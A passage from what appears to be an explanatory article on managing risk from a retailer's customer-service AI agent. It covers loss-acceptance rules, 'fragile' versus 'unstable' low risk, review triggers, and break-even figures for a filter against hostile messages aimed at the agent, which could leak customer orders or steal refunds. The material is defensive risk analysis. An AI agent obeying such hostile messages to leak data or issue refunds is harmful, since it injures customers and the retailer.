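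The University of Maryland researchers point out that the finance chief often controls the budget while the security chief has the responsibility. A simple rule about who can accept which losses can help. For example, the head of customer service could accept expected losses of up to $20,000 a year, as long as no single event could cost more than $250,000, and anything larger would go to the chief executive. Under that rule, the chief executive would have to decide whether to accept the risk of a leak even after the retailer removes bulk access, because a leak would still cost $1.5 million.

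The average can hide why a risk is low. The Open Group calls a low risk "fragile" if many people attack but a single control stops them, and "unstable" if it is low only because few people attack. If the rule that limits the agent to one customer's orders is all that prevents a leak, the risk is fragile once attacks become common, and somebody should test that rule after every update. If the company has no effective control and hasn't attracted attackers yet, the risk is unstable, and the company should watch for signs that attacks are increasing.

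A yearly review is a reasonable minimum, but some changes should trigger one immediately:

- the agent gets a new tool, a new data source or a higher refund limit
- the supplier replaces the model
- a test or a real attack succeeds in a new way
- an insurer changes the policy's wording.

The retailer can calculate some triggers in advance. With bulk access removed, the filter would pay for itself at about 23,500 hostile messages a year, assuming the same success rate. If the refund limit were $2,000 instead of $200, the expected loss from stolen refunds would rise from $4,000 to $40,000, and the filter would save $21,500, which is close to its cost. A higher limit would probably also attract more attackers, so the retailer should repeat the calculation before raising it.
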